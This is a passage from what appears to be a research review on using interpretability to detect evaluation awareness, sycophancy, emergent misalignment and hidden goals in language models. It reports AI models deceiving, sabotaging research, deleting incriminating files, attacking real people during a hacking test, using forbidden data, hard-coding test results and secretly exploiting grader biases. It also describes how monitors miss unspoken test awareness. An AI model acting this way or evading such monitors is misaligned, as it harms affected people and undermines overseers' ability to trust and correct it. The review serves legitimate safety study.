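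All four labels describe kinds of text, not a model's suspicion that it is being tested, and a library like Atlas could have included them all. This is the best case for topic labels among the states considered so far, but people still had to connect "this looks fake" with "someone is testing me". The features that had increased most on the same tests also included "Colons after JSON field names in schemas", which doesn't suggest suspicion.

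To find out what the features do, Anthropic suppressed them by steering in the opposite direction at every token. It also suppressed six other features, including "Living in a simulation or dream", and four directions made from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional". It then counted how often the model wrote that it suspected a test and how often the model took a misaligned action, such as deleting incriminating files.

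| Test | Suspicion in writing, no steering | Misaligned actions, no steering | Misaligned actions, with suppression | Misaligned actions, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on direction | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model write about tests less often. Suppressing ten random SAE features at the same strength as the chosen features had a smaller effect and caused no misaligned actions, so the misbehaviour wasn't just a result of disturbing the model. This comparison is weaker for the directions made from prompts, because Anthropic didn't match their strengths to those of the random features.

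The results don't fully establish that the features affect behaviour through suspicion of a test. The "fake or suspicious content" feature promotes the word "fraud", and the honeypots contain a lot of fraud, so suppressing the feature might make the model worse at noticing wrongdoing, whether or not it thinks the situation is real. Anthropic thinks its directions are unlikely to mix awareness with ethics, because the contrasting prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour and the texts that most activate the features don't suggest a mix either. This argument is convincing for the prompts but less convincing for a feature that promotes "fraud".

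One transcript does support Anthropic's view, because the model noticed the wrongdoing and went ahead anyway. With this feature suppressed, it trained a classifier on user data marked "do not use" and wrote that it was violating the policy. In another transcript, it learned that runoff from a mine had poisoned 47 people and kept maximising production, whereas the unsteered model had called the scenario a test and refused to take part. Anthropic adds that none of this requires strategic deception, because recognising a test might remind the model of its principles.

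The features were much less useful as detectors. Anthropic had an earlier version of the model, which misbehaved more often, respond ten times to each of 100 honeypot prompts. The features were modestly better than chance at identifying responses that mentioned a test. Among the other responses, they only weakly predicted which were misaligned. The predictions were even weaker when Anthropic used activations from the prompts alone. That analysis couldn't explain why a model behaves differently on two attempts at the same prompt, since the prompt's activations are the same both times.

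So a feature can affect behaviour when researchers steer it strongly and still be a poor detector at its normal strength. Here steering worked better than detection, whereas in Secret Agenda, steering deception features mostly failed, which left open whether those features could detect lies.

### Activations and written reasoning in 2026

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to count how often a model mentions that it might be in a test. The LessWrong forum review *where we are on evaluation awareness* argues that this is no longer enough, because Anthropic's Mythos model has behaved as if it recognised a test without any sign of this in its written reasoning.

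Anthropic included a section on measuring this unspoken awareness in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of published notes on the card, reports that the activations indicated a private suspicion in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. It also gives the shares for individual turns:

| Evidence of awareness in a turn | Share of turns |
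|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear signs in the activations | 9.4% |
| In the activations only | 6.5% |
| In the writing only | 0.8% |
| In both | 0.3% |

The activations showed clear signs of test awareness in 6.8% of turns, including 6.5% in which a monitor that read only the model's writing would have missed it. But the internal method may also miss many cases. The model wrote about a test in 1.1% of turns, and the method clearly detected awareness in only about a quarter of those, or 0.3% of all turns. If it misses most of the suspicions that the model states openly, it may miss many unspoken ones too. Or the model may sometimes write about tests out of habit, without much belief that it is being tested.

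Anthropic also used labelled features to search transcripts from the model's training. *Section 4b* of the same notes describes a system that monitored SAE features for concepts such as deception, distress and evaluation awareness. It flagged transcripts where a feature's activity was in the top 1%, grouped them and filtered them for worrying behaviour. This is a sensible use of uncertain labels, because later steps can discard false leads. But the system can't show how common a state is, because the top 1% is a relative threshold.

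The November 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 uses a stricter definition. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects awareness to something the model chose to do. Mythos 5.2 reached this score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

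These figures aren't comparable with the 29% for Mythos Preview, which counted awareness whether or not it affected the model's choices. The investigator also reviews the transcript as well as evidence from activations, so an obviously artificial scenario could make ambiguous internal evidence look like awareness. The figures could then partly reflect how test-like the text is, rather than whether the model suspects a test.

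The main complaint in cheema's post is that the card gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The criticism is fair because the direction isn't obvious. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to behave better when it suspects a test, but Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) warn in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* that a model may comply more readily with harmful requests if it thinks they have no real consequences.

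### One added line and one false belief

A small experiment on Fable 5.2 comes close to the control in which only the evidence changes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave models a task that they often solved by cheating, with and without the opening line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7% of attempts, while Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%.

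A topic label for benchmarks would apply to the added line whichever model received it, so it couldn't have been used to predict that only Fable 5.2 would change its behaviour. But the experiment used a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. The line may also have worked as a hint to behave well. A different line, saying that the task used to be a benchmark but now runs on a customer's live system, would mention the same topic but suggest that the task isn't a test. Recording activations with no added line, with the original line and with the new one would show whether a probe responds to the topic or to evidence of a test.

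An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute shows why it also matters what the model believes. In July 2026, during a test of its hacking abilities, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications.

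Mythos 5 correctly recognized that it was in a test but was mistaken about who was real. A label for "cybersecurity exercises" or a probe that detected only "this is a test" would have been correct, but neither would have revealed the mistake that made the attack dangerous.

The model's written reasoning may have been an excuse rather than a sincere mistake. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. A probe for the statement "these people are real", applied while the model was preparing the attack, could help distinguish an excuse from a false belief, if the probe had passed the same controls for topic and format.

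## Sycophancy and personas: from patterns in text to traits of a model

A model can suspect a test in a single conversation, but sycophancy is a tendency that one conversation may not reveal. Suppose a user writes, "I think the city should ban cars from the centre. Am I right?", and the model replies, "You're right." The model might support the ban no matter who asks, or it might just agree with whatever the user thinks.

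Finding out takes a second prompt that differs only in the user's opinion: "I think the city shouldn't ban cars from the centre. Am I right?" If the model now disagrees, it has supported the ban both times, so the user's opinion didn't decide the first answer. If it says "You're right" again, at least one of the answers was sycophantic. Repeating both prompts many times gives a simple measure:

S = P(model supports the ban | user supports it) − P(model supports the ban | user opposes it).

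A model that supports the ban 90% of the time with the first user and 85% with the second has an S of 0.05. A model with rates of 90% and 10% has an S of 0.8, although the first user would get much the same answers from both models. Some shift can be reasonable when the user's opinion is evidence, as a surgeon's opinion about a wound is, but an anonymous user's opinion about traffic is weak evidence.

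A topic library would label all of these prompts and answers with traffic and city planning. A tone label like "agreeable" wouldn't distinguish sycophancy from honest agreement either, because it fits both. Even the activations behind one answer may not show the difference if, as Chalmers suggests, a model can be sycophantic without any thought of sycophancy.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) runs the paired test on a large scale using ELEPHANT, a benchmark that includes 1,591 pairs of stories from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. One story in each pair is the original, and the other retells it from the opposing side. A model counts as sycophantic if, for both versions, it says the storyteller was not at fault.

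### A vector from a description

In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations for character traits such as sycophancy. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait. The description is turned into two opposed system prompts. For sycophancy, one prompt asks for sycophantic answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) explains that the other simply encourages the model to be helpful.

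The model then answers the same questions under both prompts. In the version that Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe, there are 20 questions and five phrasings of the instruction. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers keep only coherent answers that match their instruction. They average the activations over the tokens of each answer at one layer, and subtract the mean for the opposed answers from the mean for the sycophantic ones:

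v = h̄₊ − h̄₋.

Researchers can steer with v, or monitor the model with the projection h·v/‖v‖, which measures how far the activations h lie in that direction.

The judge is given one answer at a time, so it can detect flattery and eager agreement but can't determine how the model would have answered a user with the opposite view. The opposed system prompts are also the kind of contrast that led many deception probes to detect the wrong thing. A high projection might therefore indicate a flattering style or a trace of the instruction to flatter.

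The vectors work fairly well for controlling traits. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), steering against a trait as the original models generated answers reduced it from starting rates of 4% to 34% to below 6%, and the answers usually stayed coherent. Fine-tuning on examples of a trait raised it to between 89% and 100%. Preventative steering adds the trait's vector during this fine-tuning to reduce the pressure on the weights to change in that direction. It only partly suppressed the traits, and it also changed how the models handled harmful requests. This side effect mostly improved safety, except in Llama's result for sycophancy.

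A vector can reduce sycophancy even if it was made to represent something else. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) used vectors for general roles such as Skeptic and Judge. Vectors for selected roles reduced sycophancy 68% as much as a vector made for that purpose on Gemma, and 98% as much on Qwen, although they pointed in rather different directions from it. The standard method for extracting vectors can also miss traits that a model has. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the method couldn't extract some trait directions from a model, but a vector from a related fine-tuned model could supply them.

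### Agreement, praise and truth

Using a single vector for sycophancy assumes that it is one thing. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong et al., 2025) divides it into agreement with false claims and exaggerated praise, and compares both with genuine agreement. In the paper's example, a user believes that 18 − 12 is 5, and the model calls the user brilliant and also answers 5, which is both sycophantic praise and sycophantic agreement. Agreeing with a user who said 6 would be genuine agreement.

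The team kept only questions that the model answered correctly when the user offered no opinion. This filter serves the same purpose as the second prompt, because it shows what the model would have said without pressure.

In Qwen3-30B, a difference of means gave one direction each for genuine agreement, sycophantic agreement and praise. In layers 2 to 10, the two agreement directions were almost the same, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, so these layers seem to represent only that the model agrees. By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to about 0.07, and between layers 20 and 30 the directions separated the two kinds of agreement with an AUROC above 0.97. The praise direction stayed nearly at right angles to both throughout.

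The directions could split in the later layers just because the model represents truth, since every genuine agreement in these data is with a true claim and every sycophantic one is with a false claim. The split therefore doesn't prove that the model has a sycophantic state. The unsteered model also almost never agreed with a false claim, so the researchers must have supplied most of the sycophantic answers.

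Steering is a better test. If the direction for sycophantic agreement represented only "false", adding it should also make the model reject users' true claims. The table shows the average change across layers in percentage points, first for the steered behaviour and then for whichever of the other two behaviours changed more.

| Steered behaviour | Qwen3-30B, steered | Qwen3-30B, other | Llama 3.1 8B, steered | Llama 3.1 8B, other |
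|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 16.63 | 1.02 | 7.09 | 0.55 |
| Genuine agreement | 8.67 | 0.40 | 7.55 | 2.20 |
| Praise | 9.34 | 0.42 | 38.75 | 7.89 |

Steering towards sycophantic agreement hardly changed genuine agreement, so the direction represents more than falsehood. But a direction that combined "agree" with "false" might produce the same result, because its two parts would oppose each other when the user's claim was true.

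The separation was less clean in longer conversations, where a user presses a false assumption for up to five turns. A sycophancy direction learned from these conversations made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 for the genuine-agreement direction. But it raised the number of reversals by 0.14, not much more than the 0.10 for the genuine-agreement direction.

A concept library could capture praise with a tone label, because praise is visible in the words. Vennemeyer and colleagues counted all exaggerated praise as sycophantic, deserved or not. To label sycophantic agreement, an annotator would also need to know whether the claim was true and whether the model knew it.

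Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, split agreement further, into giving in on facts and giving in on opinions. They used the models' own replies to users who pushed back. In Gemma 3 12B, a probe trained on opinions detected giving in on facts with an AUROC of 0.87, and one trained on facts scored 0.91 on opinions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the corresponding scores were 0.70 and 0.61. The steering vectors for the two kinds had a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. The label "sycophancy" may therefore refer to roughly one direction in Gemma and two nearly unrelated ones in Llama.

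These transcripts also include the model's earlier position, so a reader can see the model give in. GPT-5 labelled the conversations, and a person who checked a sample agreed with 88% of its labels. A label based on text could work for this kind of sycophancy if the labelled passage covers both turns.

### The villain in GPT-4o

The best evidence that a concept learned from text can become a trait of the model comes from OpenAI's research on emergent misalignment. This is when a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced it in GPT-4o by fine-tuning the model on bad advice about subjects including health, law and car maintenance. When they asked the model trained on bad car advice for ways to make money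 quickly, its first suggestion was to rob a bank.

To see what had changed inside the fine-tuned models, they used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on GPT-4o's middle layer with ordinary pretraining text. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 44 prompts and took the 1,000 features whose average activity had increased most. They steered with these features and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. They worked out what the ten features represented only after selecting them.

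The most powerful feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and the team named it "toxic persona". Turning it up made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The increase in its activity also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

The feature also gave early warning of misalignment. It was already more active when 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model still scored 0% on the misalignment tests. Mild misalignment appeared in those tests at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test but had become more deceptive.

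A library like Atlas could easily include a concept for villains' speech, but nobody would have known from its name to watch it for signs of bad car advice. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, and the rest include "scathing review" and "first person narrative". In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw and colleagues started from labels and mostly found features that stayed inactive, whereas Wang and colleagues started from a difference between two models. Both models received the same prompts, so the subject of the prompts can't explain the increase.

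Monitoring a model in use is harder than what Wang and colleagues did. They already knew what the misbehaviour looked like, had prompts that brought it out, and could compare the model before and after a short fine-tuning. The feature separated whole models perfectly, but that doesn't show it can pick out a single bad answer.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) replicated the main result on four open-weight models. They began with the features that fine-tuning had changed most, then used the labels to choose 126 candidates, such as features for jailbreaks, manipulation and mockery. Twenty-five of these could make an aligned model misaligned. The most effective, "Harmful Jailbreak Persona" in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning. Random features from the same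 pool almost never caused misalignment. The labels were therefore informative within the pool of features that fine-tuning had changed most, though four out of five candidates failed.

### Describing others and being someone

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation for why a feature for villains' quotations would affect how a model treats its users. To predict text, a model has to predict what many people and characters would say, so it learns to represent their traits. Training it as an assistant then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. If the model represents the Assistant's traits with the same directions it learned for other characters, a label based on stories about flatterers or liars could also describe the model.

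On this account, bad advice in the training data is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is, and someone who gives such advice is more likely to be malicious in other ways. This would also explain why emergent misalignment goes away if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, because writing insecure code on request isn't a sign of malice.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested whether such directions exist before a model is trained as an assistant. A model at that stage doesn't follow system prompts, so they had it continue stories about a character called Alex. In one example, Alex is described as someone who intends to cause harm, and the model continues a story about what Alex would do with a neighbour's lost wallet. They made vectors for evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humour this way. Vectors from these third-person texts also steered the finished assistant,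 and usable ones appeared after 0.22% of OLMo 3's pretraining. The sycophancy vector probably covers only part of the trait, because the texts used to make it rarely contained emotional validation, a common form of flattery.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gave Qwen2.5 14B the same answer to read twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Because the wording of the answer was identical, the difference in activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. Nadaf repeated this for four unrelated subjects and measured how much the resulting sets of directions overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. The persona directions for different subjects overlapped by 0.513 on average, while their shared core overlapped with a similar core for topics by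 only 0.097.

Removing the persona directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding the persona directions to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. The contrast used to find these directions still depends on a system prompt, but if they captured only a trace of the word "reckless", that wouldn't explain why removing them prevents misalignment when fine-tuning uses no such prompt. The evidence comes from one model, and removing the directions also stopped it from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so the intervention may have blocked more than a persona.

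Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant character explains. A model might have goals that belong to no character. They add that researchers may find reused representations more easily than new ones, which would make reuse look more common than it is. The character can also change during a conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found a direction for the default Assistant persona, and some natural conversations moved models away from that persona.

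Reuse also makes false alarms likely. If a model uses the same direction to describe a villain and to behave like one, that direction will be active even when the model is well behaved and only writing a thriller.

Fine-tuning a model on text about villains doesn't seem to be enough to make it behave like one. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated the misalignment features, and found texts about villains, domination and people getting around rules. Fine-tuning on these human-written texts produced at most 4.58% misaligned answers, and in that case almost a third of the answers were incoherent. Fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote based on the same documents produced up to 10.42% misaligned answers, with few incoherent ones, compared with 3.96% for pairs based on random documents. Vetter and colleagues suggest that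 the synthetic pairs may attach an existing persona to the assistant's role. If so, counting the passages about villains in a training corpus would do little to predict whether the model will act like one.

### Screening training data for a trait

A persona vector can score training examples as well as a model's answers. Chen and colleagues' measure, projection difference, compares each training answer with the answer the model would have given to the same prompt:

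ΔP = (h_training − h_own)·v / ‖v‖.

A positive value suggests that training on the example will strengthen the trait. The subtraction is useful for sycophancy because training on "You're right" changes a model little if the model would have produced it anyway. Chen and colleagues used such scores to predict how training data would shift a trait and to screen large collections of chats.

*Concept Influence* (2026) tested the measure independently by filtering data that made Qwen2.5 7B more sycophantic. The measure worked better than influence functions, a standard way of estimating how each training example affects a model. It was the best method on the opinion and medical datasets.

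Yang and colleagues used a sycophancy direction to score the training data of three open models. They made the direction from pairs of answers that differed only in the final letter, which either agreed or disagreed with the user's stated opinion. In all three models, the four highest-scoring datasets came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, rather than from preference training, in which it learns to favour one answer over another. This matched the models' behaviour, since after supervised fine-tuning they were already at least 92% as sycophantic as they were after preference training. Yang and colleagues call the data scores suggestive rather than proof of a cause.

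*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reached a different conclusion about OLMo 3, which Yang and colleagues also tested. Preference training raised the rate at which the model abandoned correct answers under pushback from 12% to 32%. On Yang and colleagues' most similar test, the rate rose only from 60.5% to 63.8%. The simulated users in that test pressed harder, eventually citing sources, so the model may have given in too often before preference training for a large rise to show. For Tülu 3, both teams found that preference training slightly reduced the behaviour.

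The preference data in Blank and colleagues' study contain no obvious source of sycophancy. Only 4% of the examples have more than one turn, and a search found just 11 in which a user corrected a fact, none of them sycophantic. Using a probe-based method to remove up to 60,000 examples had little effect on sycophancy, although the method works for other behaviours. The cause seems to be spread thinly across the whole dataset.

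The sycophancy comes from which models wrote the answers. For almost half of the data, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answers and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones, and the larger model is 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller. Training on this part gave a sycophancy rate of 35%, compared with 0.6% when the preferred and rejected answers were swapped. Both runs used the same texts, so any topic labels on them would have been the same.

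Blank and colleagues then trained models with 15 different pairs of teachers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variance in the trained models' rates. A developer could therefore have anticipated the problem by asking both teachers factual questions and pushing back on their correct answers, without labelling any of the training data.

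## A hidden objective: what labelled features revealed about a goal

To test a model for sycophancy, a developer can push back on its correct answers and see whether it gives in. A hidden objective is harder to test for because the developer doesn't know what the objective is. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave a model a secret goal and asked other teams to identify it. Features for a topic were a useful clue to the goal, but the model had learned about that topic from documents written for the experiment.

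### What would count as a goal

Suppose a model recommends adding chocolate to soup. It may have a habit of adding chocolate to recipes, or its goal may be a high score from a grader that it believes likes chocolate. The recipe alone can't show which. Suppose the model then learns that the grader also likes poems about poetry. It will start writing them if its goal is a high score, but its poems won't change if it only has the habit.

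This way of telling a goal from a habit fits functionalism, the view that a mental state is a belief or a desire because of the role it plays in a larger system. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes a version that goes back to the philosopher David Lewis. The method is to collect platitudes of everyday psychology, such as "people tend to do what they believe will get them what they want", and look for the states that make them true.

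This standard is demanding when applied to activations. A representation of a goal should help select the model's actions, and its effect on them should depend on what the model believes. It should do this in many situations, including when nobody mentions the goal, and suppressing it should change what the model does. A feature that is active only on text about graders would not meet this standard.

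*AI Wellbeing* concludes that language agents can have beliefs and desires on many accounts of those states, but its examples are systems that keep their plans in readable plain English. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) leaves open whether language models have anything like enduring goals. It notes that researchers have less behavioural evidence about models than about people, but complete access to a model's internals.

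### A model that exploits its grader

Developers often train assistants with a reward model, which scores answers in place of human judges. Reward models make mistakes, and an assistant can raise its score by exploiting them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku the secret goal of exploiting these mistakes.

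*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's training. The model first learned from synthetic documents about an invented Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. These ranged from harmless ones, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, to dangerous ones, such as an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

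The other five biases provide the best evidence that the model had a goal. Its training data described them, but nobody had trained it to exploit them. It exploited them anyway, along with new biases that researchers described in the prompt. One of the five was a bias towards poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. When asked for a one-line poem, the model added such a verse about 85% of the time. A general aim of getting high ratings from reward models, combined with beliefs about what they rate highly, would explain this behaviour, whereas a collection of 47 habits would not.

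Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found the goal, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed to find it. This doesn't show how much the internals contributed, because the successful teams could also search the training data and find the documents about the Oxford paper.

The interpretability part of the audit used an SAE trained on text that included those documents. The auditors examined the features active on the token that opens the assistant's turn, where a feature can reflect tendencies the model already has before it writes anything. The features that revealed the goal were about biases in reward models.

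Anthropic researchers later examined one such feature using a transcoder also trained on the documents. In ordinary text, the feature was active almost only on passages about the invented study or its biases. But it was active in all 100 short chats on unrelated subjects. When the researchers removed the chat format and kept the words, it was active in only one, a request for a poem.

Suppressing this feature and several related ones lowered the probability of the verse about the poem from about 48% to 12%. In another test, the model listed some law schools and then added other advice. In 42% of samples it told the user to call the police about crimes, and in 56% it told the user to vote. Suppressing the features reduced these shares to 6% and zero. Most of the influence on the chocolate answer bypassed these features, so that answer was partly habitual.

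The feature therefore nearly meets the standard for a goal. It is active when nobody mentions reward models, it leads to different actions in different contexts, and suppressing it changes those actions. It is also a topic feature, and the label "biases of reward models" would have described it correctly if a library had included it. In *The Secret Agenda*, by contrast, most features labelled as deception stayed inactive while models lied.

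Even here, the label gives only the subject of the goal. The same feature might be active in every chat of a model trained to avoid these biases, and the label would be just as accurate. The auditors needed to see the model's behaviour to know whether it was exploiting the biases or avoiding them. Because the feature is active in every conversation, a monitor can't use it to identify which answers exploit a bias.

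### If no document describes the goal

In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic had AI agents play the same auditing game. Researchers can repeat the game as often as they like with agents because each one starts without knowing the answer. A single agent won 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were key to winning, although Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents.

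The agents could win with an SAE trained on text that included the synthetic documents, but failed with one trained without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see a risk that SAEs are mostly a complicated way to search for incriminating training data. They trained a new SAE on general text and gave it to a newer agent. This SAE had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias, and it didn't reliably improve the agent's results.

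A replication on Llama 3.3 70B had slightly more hopeful results. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used the same documents but a ready-made SAE that had never been trained on them. They added up each feature's activity on the token that opens the assistant's turn and examined the 20 features with the highest totals. One of these was active where the model exploited a bias, for example where it added a country's population in brackets, used pointless decimals or recommended a film. It was also active on the documents about the Oxford study.

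In the original Llama, that feature is active mainly on technical and scientific text, including chemistry and machine learning. An automatic label would have been something like "technical content", and nobody searching a list of labels for hidden goals would have picked it out. The team recognised the feature because they already knew the biases. They say they are unsure whether it would have helped an auditor who did not know them, and they do not report testing what happens when the feature is suppressed.

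So a topic feature can reveal a goal if training has taught the model to connect the goal with that topic. If no text describes a goal, the model may have only features for the separate behaviours, or a feature whose usual meaning has little to do with the goal. This limitation may matter less for goals such as seeking power or cheating graders, because ordinary training text already contains many descriptions of AI systems that do these things. A model that acquired one of those goals could reuse the existing features, much as GPT-4o seems to have reused a feature for villains' speech.

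### AuditBench: tools against plain questioning

The auditing game concerns one goal, so it can't show which tools work in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Half learned their behaviour from documents that described it, and half from conversations that demonstrated it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger form of this training. According to the paper's blog version, models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts before this step and about 2% after the stronger form.

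An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. In every audit, it could chat with the model and submitted up to ten guesses at the end. An audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Continuing many varied texts outside the chat format | 58.0 |
| Writing many varied messages as the user | 53.2 |
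| Completing answers with many varied openings | 51.6 |
| Transcripts from another auditing agent | 30.9 |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3 |

The three best tools each use a second language model to write a wide range of prompts and collect the responses, without looking inside the model being tested. When the agent had to write such prompts itself, it did no better than with ordinary chat. Steering towards honesty did harm because it often made models falsely admit to misbehaviour, and the agent then followed false leads.

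The effect of interpretability tools depended on how the models were trained. For models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession, five interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models that had learned from demonstrations, they made almost no difference. With the stronger training against confession, they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. This fits the suspicion that interpretability tools work best when a text has described the behaviour they are used to find. However, the best prompting tools also raised success most on models trained on documents, so descriptions seem to make a behaviour easier to find by any method.

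SAEs gave little benefit overall but clearly helped in one case. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation whenever someone discussed a specific law. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone, and in 8 with SAE features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. It got the topic from the features, then questioned the model until the bias became clear. But two of the prompting tools worked in 15 of 16 audits.

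In another case, a model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The SAE found a closely related feature, for "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but the topic wasn't enough for the agent, which went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, meaning that a tool can produce relevant evidence without helping an agent reach the right answer.

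AuditBench is better evidence about hidden behaviours than about goals. One of its 14 behaviours, becoming steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation, needs no goal. Another, a secret preference for Russia's interests, is closer to a goal. AuditBench also warns that narrow training may leave unusually readable traces, which could make these models easier to audit than one whose goal had developed gradually.

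Concealment probably matters a great deal too. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag two harmless ones. The three models had not been trained to hide their sabotage.

### Asking the activations a question

A fixed library can return only its own labels, but a decoder that generates ordinary English could produce a whole statement, such as "the model expects the grader to reward even numbers", which includes an attitude as well as the relation between the concepts. Such statements are much closer to the thought log that Chalmers wants.

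Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of language models to answer questions about activations. The oracle's prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the researchers add an activation v from the model under study to the oracle's own activation h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

The scaling makes the added vector as long as the one already there, so activations from different sources have a similar influence.

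The training set had about a million examples. Some were questions about a system prompt the oracle couldn't see, such as "What is the assistant's tone?" Others were yes/no questions about a text, or requests for the words just before or after the activations. The researchers knew the right answers because they had the original text. No example came from a fine-tuned model.

They then tested the oracles on twenty models that had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever using it. The oracles named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that followed secret encoded instructions, the oracles were right 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method.

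Another test was closer to detecting a harmful tendency. It used six models trained to give bad advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports. From the difference between each model's activations before and after this training, the oracle could generally identify the subject of the advice, which earned 2 points out of 5. A higher score required recognising that something was wrong with the model. The oracle therefore found a topic, even though it was free to describe anything. But only one of the six models gave harmful answers outside its subject, so the oracle may have had little else to find.

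Oracles could also answer correctly without reading a model's state, because activations contain a lot of information about the surrounding text and an oracle could reconstruct that text and answer from it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that this makes oracles hard to evaluate. An oracle that reports that a model is lying may only have detected that the conversation is about a crime, as the annotator of a topic library could.

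Models that hide a secret word offer a way to rule this out. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied a related kind of decoder to three models that read the same text but hid different words. The decoder gave a different answer for each model, so it can't have been working from the text alone. The same design could test for goals by giving several models the same conversation but different secret aims.

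An oracle's answers can also be guesses. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles are often wrong and are not trained to express uncertainty. This is a serious weakness in an audit, because the question "What is the model's hidden goal?" already implies that there is one.

### Rebuilding an activation from its description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid leading questions by asking no question at all. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. One, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a short English text z. The other, the reconstructor, tries to recover h from z alone. Training minimises the average of

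‖h − R(z)‖²,

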